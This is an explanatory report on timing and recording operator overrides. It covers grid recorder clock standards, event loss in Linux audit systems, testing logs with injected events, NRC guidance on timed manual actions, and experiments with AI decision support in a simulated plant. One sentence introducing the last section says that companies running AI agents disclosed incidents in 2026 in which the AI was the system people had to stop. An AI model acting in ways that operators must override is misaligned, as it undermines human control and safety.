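### Clock and recording rules in North America

The blackout led to a standard for recorders on the high-voltage grid. Two of the Task Force's recommendations called for time-synchronized recorders and better data for computer models of the grid. NERC's board adopted the standard, PRC-002-2, in November 2014, more than 11 years after the blackout. NERC cited both recommendations when it asked federal regulators to approve the standard.

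PRC-002 requires three kinds of record from selected parts of the grid. Sequence-of-events records show when circuit breakers open and close. Fault records show the currents and voltages around a short circuit. Dynamic disturbance records show slower swings in power, voltage and frequency across a region.

The 2014 version requires the clocks in this equipment to be within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). One clock can be 2 milliseconds fast and another 2 milliseconds slow, so time stamps from two substations reliably show which event came first only if the events are more than 4 milliseconds apart. Four milliseconds is about a quarter of one cycle of the grid's alternating current, and this precision is more than enough to order the main events of the 2003 cascade.

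The limit applies to the clock, not the finished time stamp. A breaker's position contacts may move slightly later than its main contacts, and the recorder needs time to process the signal. A company could therefore meet the standard and still have time stamps that are wrong by more than 2 milliseconds.

In February 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved PRC-002-5 to replace PRC-002-4. According to FERC (2025), the new version clarifies which equipment the standard covers and adds requirements for collecting, sharing and formatting data. FERC does not describe any change to the clock limit.

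The same order approved PRC-028-1, which extends event recording to solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through inverters, many of which the existing standard did not cover. Owners must install the equipment in phases, finishing by 2030, but can ask for more time if, for example, suppliers deliver late. If a recorder fails, the owner must repair it within a set time or submit a repair plan.

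One reason for the extension, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024), is that poor time resolution in inverters' event recorders has hindered disturbance analysis.

These rules would have solved much of the investigators' timing problem in 2003 but would not have fixed FirstEnergy's alarm log. They cover breakers and electrical measurements, but investigating an override also requires the alarms on the operator's screen, the commands, and the names of the people or programs that issued them. PRC-002 also sets no minimum share of entries that a control room's log must retain during an alarm flood, so a company that wants to know what share its log retains has to measure it.

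### How many events audit systems drop under load

The best recent measurements of log entries lost under heavy load come from computer security. An audit system records system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file, write data or start another program. Researchers can measure the loss by running a program that makes a known number of calls and counting how many reach the log.

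Two papers from 2022 had already described the problem. *Ellipsis* explains that Linux's standard audit system loses events when system calls arrive faster than a separate program can empty the audit message buffer. *Kellect* reports that Sealighter, an event collector for Windows, began to lose data in the second round of a heavy test. Later studies measured the loss.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, tested three widely used Linux audit systems on machines with 1 to 32 cores. Their script started one busy process per processor core. Each process alternated between writing data, which creates an event, and counting, which does not. The researchers controlled the event rate during 30-second runs by changing the balance between the two.

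With one core, the audit system Sysdig lost 31 percent of events on a virtual machine and 33 percent on a physical one. With 32 cores, it lost 98.5 and 98.9 percent. The buffer formula explains most of the difference. Sysdig has a buffer for each core, but a single thread (one sequence of instructions) reads them all. If that thread could handle 69 percent of the events from one core, it could handle only 69 ÷ 32, or about 2 percent, of the events from 32 equally busy cores. The predicted loss is 98 percent, close to what Jiang and colleagues measured. They also found that larger buffers did not eliminate the loss.

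LTTng, the second system, lost no events with one core because its buffers can grow. But with 32 cores it lost 72 percent of events on the virtual machine and about 60 percent on the physical one. Linux Audit, the third system, lost nearly all events once the load reached 1 percent of its maximum.

Jiang and colleagues built an alternative, NoDrop, which gives every thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to process its own entries before it can continue. A program that produces a flood of events therefore slows itself down, and NoDrop lost no events in the tests. Compared with running without event collection, a web server running beside the busy script was at most 5.1 percent slower on a one-core virtual machine and at most 0.5 percent slower with 32 cores.

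Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, also found heavy losses, even with modest loads. They ran single-threaded programs, including one that imitated a mail server, on a two-core computer. At full speed, the research system CamFlow lost about 66 percent of the events they counted, and another, PROVBPF, lost about 98 percent.

The researchers then added pauses to the test programs to find the rate at which each audit system could keep up. Sysdig captured everything once the programs ran about three times more slowly, and CamFlow did so once they ran 8 to 16 times more slowly. This is good evidence that the event rate caused the loss, because the programs did the same work each time.

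| System | How it handles a flood | Test | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | One thread reads a buffer for each core | 1 core | 31 to 33% |
| Sysdig | Same | 32 cores | 98.5 to 98.9% |
| LTTng | One thread reads buffers that can grow | 32 cores | About 60 to 72% |
| CamFlow | A separate program writes the log | Mail server, one thread | About 66% |
| PROVBPF | Small programs inside the operating system collect events | Mail server, one thread | About 98% |
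| Tracee and Tetragon | Same approach as PROVBPF | Mail server, up to 12 cores | About 90% |
| NoDrop | Each thread processes its own entries | 1 to 32 cores | None |
| eAudit | Entries travel in batches | 1 to 12 cores | None |

Sekar and colleagues designed eAudit to reduce the cost of each entry. Without batches, the system spent about 0.8 microseconds placing each entry in a shared buffer and 2.9 microseconds waking the program that reads it. eAudit normally collects 100 entries before using the shared buffer and wakes the reader once for every eight batches:

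0.8 ÷ 100 + 2.9 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds per entry

With this change, eAudit lost no events even at 17 million calls a second, whereas it had lost more than half the events in many multi-core tests without it. eAudit sends a batch after about 16 milliseconds even if it is not full, to limit the delay that batching adds.

Jiang and colleagues found that Linux Audit lost nearly all events, while Sekar and colleagues found that it lost no events but made the test programs run five to eight times more slowly. Different software versions and settings probably explain the disagreement, since Linux Audit can either make programs wait when its queue is full or let them continue and drop events. A logging product's reputation is therefore weak evidence of how a plant's own installation will perform.

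The percentages don't transfer to control rooms, because these tests produced up to millions of events a second, far more than even a severe alarm flood. But entries can be lost in the same way wherever one program has to write entries from many sources, and a slower logger will overflow at a lower rate. Loss also depends on the type of load. Sysdig lost almost nothing while a computer was compiling the Linux kernel, because that task keeps the processor busy but makes relatively few system calls. A plant that tests its log by running the processors at full capacity could therefore see no loss, even though the log might still lose entries during an alarm flood.

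The choice between losing entries and making programs wait directly affects override latency. On an office server, a delay may be acceptable for the sake of a complete log, but in a control system it could hold up an alarm or a command and so slow the override. A good test should therefore measure the delay to commands as well as the number of missing entries. A plant can often avoid the choice by adding writing capacity or logging fewer trivial events.

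### Testing a log with injected events

The security researchers could measure loss because they knew how many events to expect. A control room can measure loss the same way by injecting numbered events at known times and comparing them with the log. The method has five steps.

1. Prepare a list of events outside the logging system. Each has a number, a planned time, a type, a value and a source.
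2. Inject them with equipment that has its own synchronized clock, and record the actual time of each. The signals should enter where the plant's sensors do, because events that go straight into the database would skip most of the stages at which loss occurs.
3. Start at a routine rate and increase it in steps to beyond the worst flood on record, including short bursts.
4. Read the log continuously during the test, to find out when each entry becomes visible.
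5. Let the backlog clear, export the log and match its entries to the list by number.

The sequence numbers have to be part of the injected events. If the database assigns them on arrival, an event lost in a buffer never gets one, and the sequence in the log will look unbroken. Engineers should use a test system or spare inputs for high-rate tests, since a false trip signal on a live plant could shut it down.

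Five injected events can show each kind of error. The times in this made-up example are in seconds after 10:00:00.

| Number | True time | Logged time | True source | Logged source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4001 | 0.000 | 0.004 | Operator A | Operator A |
| 4002 | 0.050 | Missing | Automatic trip | None |
| 4003 | 0.100 | 2.300 | Automatic trip | Automatic trip |
| 4004 | 0.150 | 2.100 | Operator B | Operator A |
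| 4005 | 0.200 | 2.400 | Automatic trip | Automatic trip |

- Completeness is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent.
- Time-stamp error is 4 milliseconds for the first event and about 2 seconds for the other three that survived.
- Events 4003 and 4004 are in the wrong order.
- Attribution is right for 3 of the 4 surviving entries.

Delay and time-stamp error are separate results, because an entry with a correct time stamp can still reach the operator late, as at Three Mile Island. To test event order, it helps to inject pairs of events at intervals such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 milliseconds and report the shortest interval at which the log always records their order correctly. An attribution test should include commands from at least two operators, an automatic function and any AI system that can issue commands, since some of those AI systems are subject to their own logging requirements.

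The overall completeness of a log can hide a serious gap. Suppose a test injects 10,000 events and 60 are missing:

9,940 ÷ 10,000 = 99.4 percent

Now suppose that 600 of the events came in the busiest minute, and that 54 of the 60 missing events were among them:

| Period | Events injected | Missing | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest minute | 600 | 54 | 91% |
| Rest of the test | 9,400 | 6 | 99.94% |
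| Whole test | 10,000 | 60 | 99.4% |

An event in the busiest minute was about 140 times as likely to be missing from the log as one at any other time. Overall completeness also depends on how long the test lasts. Several more quiet hours would have brought it even closer to 100 percent without any improvement in the log. A report should therefore give completeness for the busiest minute as well as for the whole test.

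The loss also limits how many overrides an analyst can time, because each latency needs an entry for the cue and another for the effect. If each had a 91 percent chance of surviving, and the losses were independent, the chance of having both would be:

0.91 × 0.91 = 83 percent

About one override in six would have no measurable latency. Most of these would come from the busiest periods, when operators are likely to be slowest, so the average of the remaining latencies would be too short. In practice, an overflowing buffer tends to lose several consecutive entries at once. If the cue and the effect are close together, both may disappear, and the analyst may not know the override took place.

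Because losses come in runs, one busy minute of 600 events gives less evidence than 600 independent events would, so the engineers should repeat the flood several times. Even when n independent events produce no losses, the true loss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence, which is 0.5 percent for 600 events.

A load test might not have found the fault at FirstEnergy, where the alarm process stalled on one event and the buffers overflowed afterwards. The test should therefore inject many types of alarm as well as alarms at high rates, and engineers should repeat a short version after every restart. When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the server at 15:08, the startup checks showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the operators whether alarms were working. NERC concluded that a full test at that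 point would have revealed the frozen alarm software. A single injected alarm that failed to appear would have been enough to reveal the fault 58 minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

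## Proving there is time to act, 2007 to the present

The time rules of the 1980s and 1990s let a designer assume how long operators would need. In its 2007 guidance, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, the NRC asked plants to time a crew carrying out the action. The guidance covers work outside the control room during a fire, such as closing a valve by hand or pulling a fuse, but the same method suits most overrides.

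The guidance goes back to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged the cables of both the main and the backup safety equipment. New rules then required plants to separate the two sets of cables, for example with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Thermo-Lag, a material many plants used for these barriers, turned out in the early 1990s not to last the required time. Some plants never replaced it and relied, without the NRC's approval, on operators to work the equipment by hand. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules, although it accepted that manual actions could be safe under certain conditions. It began writing those conditions into a new rule, but abandoned the rule and issued them as guidance for staff who review exemption requests.

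### Feasible and reliable actions

An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

Both depend on more than time. The instruments that show the need for the action have to survive the fire, and operators must be able to reach the equipment and find it working. They need written procedures, training, tools and a way to communicate. Nobody assigned to the action should also be fighting the fire or running the control room. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the NRC generally advises against relying on the action.

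Preventive and reactive actions need different timelines. A crew takes a preventive action as soon as it locates the fire, for example by pulling fuses so that a relief valve cannot open by itself. A reactive action corrects something the fire has already done, such as causing that valve to open. For reactive actions, the plant has to assume that the damage happens at the moment that leaves the least time to respond, which may not be the earliest moment. For example, a backup diesel generator that is already running might fail within three minutes of losing its cooling water. If the cooling had failed before anyone needed the generator, the operators would probably have kept it off to save it for later.

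A fire can cause damage before operators finish a preventive action. Where this is reasonably possible, the plant should also measure how long operators take to correct the damage, for example by reopening a valve that the fire has closed.

### Running a timed demonstration

The NRC's method has five main steps.

1. Choose an established crew at random, and not only from those that have trained recently.
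2. Leave people and tools where they would normally be. Nobody should collect the keys and ladders beforehand.
3. Show the alarms and false readings on the plant's training simulator, and let the control room crew diagnose the problem, find the procedures and send people out.
4. Have the operators work as they would in a fire. If they would need breathing apparatus, they put it on and communicate through it.
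5. Time the diagnosis and every action, and stop the clock when the operators have confirmed that the action worked.

Operators cannot turn some valves while the reactor is running. Plant staff can time the task during a shutdown or, if that isn't possible, ask several people for independent estimates.

One successful demonstration is enough to show that an action is feasible, and it can cover several similar actions. Complex actions need repeat demonstrations, which also reveal changes in the plant, such as a blocked route. However, a single run cannot show how long a slow crew would take, because a crew chosen at random is as likely to be faster than the typical crew as slower.

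### Adding time for what the demonstration leaves out

A demonstration usually lacks smoke, toxic gas, radiation, and the noise, hoses and wet floors of firefighting. The operators also know they are not in danger. One run covers only one fire location and one route, and it may not include unexpected problems such as a locked door or a faulty radio. The plant can account for these gaps by using a cautious estimate of the time required, or by adding minutes for each one.

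In 2004 the NRC brought together six specialists in plant operations, inspection, fire risk and human factors to work out how many minutes might be reasonable. It had searched for measured data and found none it could use directly. In the most detailed example, a fire threatens a cooling-water system and the control room sends out two operators. The middle column gives assumed times for a demonstration, and the last column gives the panel's estimates for a real fire.

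| Step | Demonstration (minutes) | Real fire (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| They travel to their posts and call in by radio | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Control room starts one cooling train and stops the other | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| One operator pulls three breakers | 3 | 4.5 to 6 |
| The other closes a valve by hand | 4 | 5 to 14 |
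| The first operator goes to another room and opens a pump breaker | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| Control room checks the result | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Total for each panel member | 24 | 28 to 46 |

The total times are 17 to 92 percent longer than the time taken in the demonstration. The panel disagreed most about the valve, which was in a room where water from nearby sprinklers might have reached the floor.

Another example was the simple job of pulling fuses, which took nine minutes when demonstrated. The experts first estimated privately that a real fire would add between 1 and 30 minutes. After they explained their reasons to each other, the range narrowed to 9 to 18 minutes. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be, and the NRC warns that one dominant member can sway a panel. For a reactive version of the same job, the first estimates ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 times the demonstrated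 time, and the panel had no time left to revise them.

The panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly to allow time to correct errors. The NRC included this factor of two as an example and did not require it.

That caution was justified. The panel wanted a low probability of failure, and the NRC gave 1 percent as an illustration. On the lognormal time-reliability curve, allowing twice the median time meets that figure only if σ, which measures how much crews' times differ, is about 0.3 or less. The Oak Ridge simulator times implied values of 0.45 and above, and at 0.45 about 6 percent of crews would be too late. The comparison is rough because much of the work in a fire is walking and turning valves, and the time this takes may vary less than the time needed for diagnosis.

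### The industry's objection

When the NRC asked for comments on a draft, a group of boiling-water reactor owners objected that its requirements were too theoretical. Analysts already made pessimistic assumptions about the size and spread of a fire, and the group called the need for manual actions "an analytical artifact" of those assumptions. It argued that also having to identify every possible delay would be very hard in practice. It complained, too, that plants did not have to simulate noise or stiff valve wheels for other emergencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, thought the draft suited a detailed study of one action but not a plant that relied on many.

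In its published replies, the NRC said the uncertainties "genuinely exist". The manual actions replaced barriers and distance, which are typically more reliable than people. If one fire could damage both the main and the backup equipment, the manual action had to succeed.

The NRC did change the draft, though. It replaced wording that sounded like a requirement with words such as "should" and "consider", and explained that reviewers should apply each criterion only as far as it is relevant. It also said that a plant needs less extra time if its demonstration is more realistic or its estimate of the time available is already pessimistic.

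This trade-off addresses the industry's best argument, that a plant could end up counting the same caution twice. Suppose an analyst assumes that a fire destroys everything in a room at once and calculates that the crew has 20 minutes. If a realistic fire would leave 30, the estimate already contains 10 spare minutes that can cover a slow crew. But the plant has to show where those 10 minutes come from, because calling an assumption "conservative" does not show how much time it provides.

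### Calculating the time margin

The time margin compares the spare time with the time the crew needs:

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

Suppose a fault will cause harm after 40 minutes. The crew gets the first cue after 5 minutes, then needs 8 minutes to diagnose the problem and 10 to act.

- Time available: 40 − 5 = 35 minutes
- Time required: 8 + 10 = 18 minutes
- Time margin: (35 − 18) ÷ 18 = 94 percent

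This is just short of the panel's factor of two, a margin of 100 percent. The crew would have to be half a minute faster to reach it. If the analyst forgot to subtract the cue delay, the margin would appear to be 122 percent.

A slower diagnosis reduces the margin quickly:

| Diagnosis (minutes) | Time required (minutes) | Spare time (minutes) | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
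| 12 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| 16 | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| 25 | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 40 | −5 | −13% |

Each extra minute of diagnosis reduces the spare time and increases the time required. If diagnosis takes eight minutes longer, the margin is 35 percent. If the cue comes eight minutes later instead, the margin is 50 percent, even though the crew has nine spare minutes in both cases.

A plant should therefore report its time margin in minutes as well as a percentage. The percentage is useful for delays that grow with the length of the job, such as slower movement in protective clothing, but spare minutes are more useful for fixed delays. For example, a two-minute action with four minutes available has a margin of 100 percent, but one locked door could use up both spare minutes.

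Diagnosis may also involve people outside the control room. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Fire Engineering noted that decision makers in a severe accident might include government officials and regulators. It also counted the change from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines as part of the response time. A demonstration with only the control room crew would miss delays elsewhere.

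Assuming a shorter diagnosis time increases the calculated time margin, even if crews respond no faster. An industry white paper proposed a method for relying on operators when a failure of the digital control system coincided with an accident. If at least two separate alarms prompted the operators, the method allowed about one minute for diagnosis, roughly the time it allowed for one simple control action. In the example above, that would raise the margin from 94 to 218 percent.

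NRC staff (2008) called instant diagnosis unrealistic because a failure of this kind would set off a cascade of alarms. They wanted confirmation from real-time simulations and asked whether the paper's 15- and 30-minute limits started at the event or at its first indication.

### The 2019 standard for time-limited actions

Earlier editions of ANS-58.8 gave designers minimum times. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives criteria and methods for "identifying, calculating, validating, tracking, and documenting" the time requirements of individual actions. It covers time-limited manual actions related to the accidents a plant must be able to withstand or to the basis of its license.

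For the 18-minute action above, a plant could carry out the five tasks like this:

- **Identify** the action as time-limited, because the safety analysis relies on someone completing it.
- **Calculate** the 35 minutes available from the behavior of the plant.
- **Validate** the 18 minutes required by timing crews.
- **Track** both figures when the plant changes. If a new security gate adds four minutes to the operator's route, the margin falls to 59 percent.
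- **Document** the assumptions, the events that started and stopped the clock, and the results.

Tracking the time margin can catch reductions that a single demonstration would miss. A new gate, fewer people on shift or a rewritten procedure can shrink the margin long after the crew has passed the test, even though none of these looks like a change to the action itself.

The 2019 text is still current. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed it on October 4, 2024, and its designation is now ANS-58.8-2019 (R2024). One sales listing marks the 2019 printing as superseded as of a few days later, apparently by the reaffirmed version.

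### Alarm response as a protection layer

Chemical plants and refineries face the same question when they decide whether a safety analysis may rely on an operator's response to an alarm. Their protection comes in layers. Akintoye and Harrow describe the ordinary control system as the first layer, alarms and the operator's response as the second, and an automatic safety system as the third. An analyst estimates the risk by multiplying:

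accident frequency = frequency of the fault × probability that each layer fails

Suppose cooling fails once in 10 years, operators fail to respond correctly one time in 10, and the automatic system fails one time in 100. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one accident in 10,000 years. If the operators actually failed half the time, accidents would be five times as frequent.

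The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank's level sensor failed, and the high-level alarm never reached the operator because it depended on the same sensor. A separate safety switch then failed to stop the flow, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

A plant should therefore count an alarm response as an independent layer only under these conditions:

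- The alarm and the equipment the operator would use do not depend on whatever caused the fault, or on another layer in the same calculation.
- The alarm calls for a specific action that operators have practiced.
- The operator has enough time, including the time the equipment needs.
- The plant can test the response and keep records of the results.

The time condition means dividing the process safety time among the sensor, the operator and the final equipment, such as a valve. The process itself also needs time to respond. Suppose the hazard would occur 30 minutes after the failure, the sensor takes 4 minutes to raise the alarm, the valve takes 2 minutes to close, and the temperature keeps rising for another 3:

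time left for the operator = 30 − 4 − 2 − 3 = 21 minutes

This barely meets the lower end of EEMUA's 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. If the valve needed 5 minutes, only 18 minutes would be left and the alarm would no longer qualify. So a maintenance test that finds a slow valve can change what the plant may expect of its operators.

The alarms in Akintoye and Harrow's examples fell short of that range even without any allowance for the valve or the process.

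An earlier alarm would help more in some of these cases than in others. In a distillation column, the pressure was normally 0.6 bar, with an alarm at 0.9 and a design limit of 5.3. If the pressure rose steadily, lowering the alarm to the normal pressure would give the operator only about 7 percent more time to respond, so this hazard needs automatic protection. The liquid level at the bottom of the same column was normally 33 percent, with an alarm at 20 and a limit of 5. If the level fell steadily, raising that alarm to 30 percent would give the operator two-thirds more time, although ordinary fluctuations might then set it off.

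### Measuring the failure rate with drills

A failure rate of one in ten is only an assumption until the plant tests its operators. In a useful drill, the alarm appears on a simulator without warning, and the crew passes only if the correct action takes effect within the time available. Asking operators what they would do is cheaper, but it tests only whether they know the answer, since they don't have to notice the alarm.

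The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of drills. The difficulty is that a plant needs many drills:

| Claimed failure rate | Drills needed with no failures | Drills needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 46 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |

These numbers give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than the claim. Five crews each doing four drills a year would need 18 months to complete 30 drills and 15 years to complete 300. Drills can therefore support a claim of one in ten for a particular alarm, but hardly a claim of one in 100.

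The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. If the same five crews repeat the same drill, they learn the answer, and the later results measure their memory of the exercise more than their response to a fault. Using several alarms reduces this problem, but the combined rate can hide one that crews often get wrong. Reporting each alarm separately is better, even if the uncertainty range is wide.

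Full demonstrations take even more time than drills. The NRC acknowledges in its fire guidance that it may be impractical for every crew to perform one within a 12-month training cycle. It lets crews take turns demonstrating the complex actions until all have done them, with ordinary training in between.

### Scoring how close operators came to failure

Two crews can pass the same drill even if one finishes early and the other almost lets the plant shut down. *Simulator based performance metrics to estimate reliability of control room operators* (Iqbal and Srinivasan, 2018) proposed two measures that capture this difference.

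- Margin to failure, also called margin of failure, is the distance between the worst value of a critical reading, such as temperature, and its shutdown limit.
- Available time is whatever remains of the allowed time once all readings are back to normal. In the terms used above, this is spare time, and not the time available.

The two measures can give conflicting results. An operator may fix the problem quickly but let the temperature come close to the limit, or keep it well below the limit but take a long time to restore normal operation. A run that barely succeeds is a near miss, which a count of passes would not show.

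Iqbal and Srinivasan tested the measures on 128 students who ran a simulated ethanol plant. The reactor's temperature sensor stuck, so the automatic control began to work from a false reading. The students had five minutes to bring the plant back to normal. Of the 76 novices, 32 succeeded (42 percent). The other 52 students, whom the researchers called "experts", had used the simulator before, and 28 of them succeeded (54 percent).

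They took the higher success rate as a sign of greater expertise, but the evidence for that is weak, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if experience had no effect. The experienced group also stayed further from the temperature limit, and its margins varied less, with a spread of 0.60 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But these comparisons include only the 60 participants who succeeded. The other 68 did not restore the plant within the five-minute limit, so their response times are censored, meaning the full times are unknown. Leaving them out makes both groups look faster than they were. If we include them, the typical experienced student finished just within the limit, and the typical novice did not finish in time.

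The study also counted an emergency shutdown by the participant as a failure. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the plant running, but in a test of overrides, a timely shutdown may be the right action, as it would have been at Milford Haven.

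## Operators working with AI and supervising it, 2024 to 2026

In an override, an AI system can either advise the operator who has to act or be the system that someone has to stop. Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant timed people in the first situation. Companies that run AI agents disclosed several incidents involving the second in 2026.

### Three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant

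*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers and a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The volunteers were 21 to 61 years old, with a mean age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, along with some doctoral candidates and professors. They understood the process, but few had worked in a control room. Each watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training.

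The participants sat in front of three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed diagram of one section, and a support screen with the alarm list. The plant had 80 alarms. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, and each group had one more kind of support than the group before.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
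| 2 | Colored by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Colored by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colored by priority | On screen | Yes |

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI system, in which a model based on the plant's physical equations can identify a fault before any alarm sounds. A suggestion box then shows the cause and a shortened procedure. If a step needs a number, such as a flow setting, a second program proposes an exact value, which the box shows only if it lies within the range the first model calculated. Participants made every change themselves and could use the ordinary procedures instead of the suggested ones.

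Everyone faced three scenarios in the same order:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and the flow of nitrogen into the tank stops. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure falls too low.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A cooling-water fault threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off an alarm flood. Only a worker in the field can repair it, so the operator has to keep the reactor's temperature under control for 18 minutes.

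The researchers also asked questions, usually in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes of each run, to test how well participants understood the situation. For the first question, they named two alarms and asked which one to check first, although nobody narrows the list to two in a real plant. In the AI group's version, they asked what the AI suggestion was about, so groups 3 and 4 differed in their prompts as well as their support.

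### What the simulator log measured

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analyzed data from 87 of the participants. They used the simulator's log of plant readings and operator actions to calculate three durations, each measured from the fault, which occurred 60 seconds into the run.

| Measure | When the clock stops |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | First control action: the participant switches the affected control from automatic to manual |
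| Response time | Last relevant action: the final adjustment of the nitrogen valve (scenario 1) or the switch to the backup supply (scenario 2) |
| Recovery time | The low-pressure alarm clears |

Recovery time is the closest of the three to override latency because it ends with an effect on the plant. But all three include the cue delay, and this complicates the comparison between groups. Suppose an ordinary alarm sounds 60 seconds after a fault, while the AI system displays a warning after 10 seconds. If participants in both groups act 40 seconds after their first cue, the reaction times are:

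- without AI: 60 + 40 = 100 seconds
- with AI: 10 + 40 = 50 seconds

The AI group's reaction time was half as long, although its members were no faster once they had a cue. The extra 50 seconds would benefit the plant, but an earlier ordinary alarm might provide them too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to report when each participant received the first warning.

Response time can also make a faster participant look slower. Someone who sets the valve correctly after two minutes and makes a small correction after six gets a response time of six minutes, while someone who makes one rough adjustment after three minutes appears twice as fast.

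In scenario 3, "response time" instead measures how long the participant kept the cooling system's temperature from spiking, up to the full 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. Times for participants who lasted until the end are censored. Group 2 had significantly longer response times than group 1. Amazu and colleagues discuss this as if it were a drawback, but by their definition it means group 2 performed better.

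The same confusion may affect Abbas and colleagues' results. They rescaled each measure and averaged it over the three scenarios. If they used the same definition of response time, their average combines two scenarios where a short time is good with one where it is bad.

The choice of equipment also affects audit fidelity. The log recorded how many procedures participants opened on a screen, but it had no data on the paper booklets. The Oak Ridge researchers' data from the 1980s had the same gap.

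### Faster responses with AI support

To measure the effect of AI support, Amazu and colleagues compared group 4 with group 3, which had the same alarms and on-screen procedures. In the table, "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No clear difference |
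| Response time | No clear difference | Shorter with AI | No clear difference |
| Recovery time | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
| Share of runs that failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

AI support made participants faster in the two easier scenarios but did not clearly reduce failures in any scenario. In scenario 1, almost everyone succeeded, so there was little room for improvement. In scenario 2, however, the AI group had significantly better outcomes on a scale from a safe tank to an implosion.

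The researchers made many comparisons, and at the 5 percent level about one in 20 would be significant by chance. For AI support, 15 of 34 comparisons were significant, compared with about two expected by chance, which is good evidence of a real effect. For on-screen procedures compared with paper, only 3 of 31 were significant, so the case for moving procedures to a screen is weak.

Their accuracy results are hard to use. They define accuracy as a squared error, so a high score should be bad, but they describe high scores as good. They also replaced six missing values with zero, which would be a perfect score if the measure is an error.

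The AI group was faster but may have been less aware of the situation. Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without AI support, apparently from the same set of experiments, so their findings are not independent confirmation. The AI group reported a lower workload but also scored lower on situational awareness. The results do not support the increase in awareness mentioned in the paper's abstract. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked mainly at the suggestion box rather than the full procedure.

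That habit would matter most when the AI system was wrong. But Abbas and colleagues treated the system's suggested control values as ideal, so their experiment cannot show how long people would take to notice and override a bad suggestion. A plant considering such a system needs this measurement at least as much as the time people take to follow good advice.

The two papers also differ on overall performance. Amazu and colleagues found it better with AI in scenarios 1 and 2, while Abbas and colleagues found it higher without AI. Both papers base their performance rating on recovery time, which was shorter with AI, so the AI group should have rated better. Abbas and colleagues may have used the highest number for poor performance, which could explain the difference.

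Abbas and colleagues report an earlier nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent. The formaldehyde experiments also found a gain in speed, but no clear reduction in errors.

### The alarm flood

Most participants failed Scenario 3, the only one with an alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues estimated the chance of success with two statistical models, which ranked the groups differently.

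| Model, scenario 3 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the first model, group 2 did best, with colored alarms and paper procedures. In the second, the AI group did best. The way each model handles the groups probably explains most of the disagreement. The Bayesian network treats them as four separate categories, so any of them can come out on top. The logistic regression treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4:

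ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × group number + terms for the other measurements

Here p is the probability of failure, and b₁ is a single number that the model estimates from all the data, so each step to the next group has the same effect on the left side of the equation. If going from group 1 to group 2 helps, then in the model going from group 3 to group 4 must help equally, unless the other measurements offset it. The model's ranking of the AI group is therefore weak evidence that AI support helps in a flood.

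The Bayesian network's ranking is more believable, but its percentages rest on only 21 to 23 people per group. A direct comparison of failure rates favored colored alarms over white ones (p = 0.034), but this result is only suggestive because it was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups. The difference between groups 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.176), and the researchers did not directly test the AI group against group 1 or 2.

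The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the alarm flood. Scenario 3 involved a different part of the plant and a fault that nobody in the control room could repair, and it always came last. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give some participants the same fault with few alarms.

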